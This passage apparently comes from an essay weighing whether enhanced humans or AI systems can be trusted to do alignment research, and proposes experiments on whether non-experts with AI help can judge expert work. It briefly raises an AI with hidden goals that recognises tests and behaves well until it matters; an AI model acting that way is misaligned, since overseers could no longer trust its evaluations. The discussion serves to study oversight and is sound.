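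But enhanced humans' work would be hard to check too. If people far more intelligent than Einstein designed an aligned AI, ordinary people might not understand the design either. Yudkowsky and Soares would trust the designers because they have human motives. That is a good reason not to expect sabotage, but honest designers can still make mistakes, and nobody less intelligent could tell. So the case for preferring enhanced humans requires both that their motives are safer and that they would make fewer honest mistakes. The first claim is plausible, but there is little evidence for the second at the level of ability Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

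AI has an advantage here because researchers can test it now and as often as they like. They can give it thousands of flawed designs, count how many it misses and repeat the test on the next model. But an AI with hidden goals might recognise the test and behave well until it mattered, as Yudkowsky's thief does when he returns the ten dollars.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would provide evidence on this dispute. One is to give non-experts AI help with problems that normally only experts can judge, and see whether they reach the right conclusions. Another is to use research projects that finished after the AI's training data ended, so that the researchers know the answers but the AI wasn't trained on them. If non-experts with AI help rejected nearly all the flawed work, the case for automation would be much stronger. If they did better than they would without AI but greatly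 overestimated how often they were right, as the people who took the law school test with ChatGPT did, that would be a serious warning. Even a good result wouldn't show that people could judge a superintelligent AI's work, because such an AI would be much further from experts and non-experts in ability than they are from each other.
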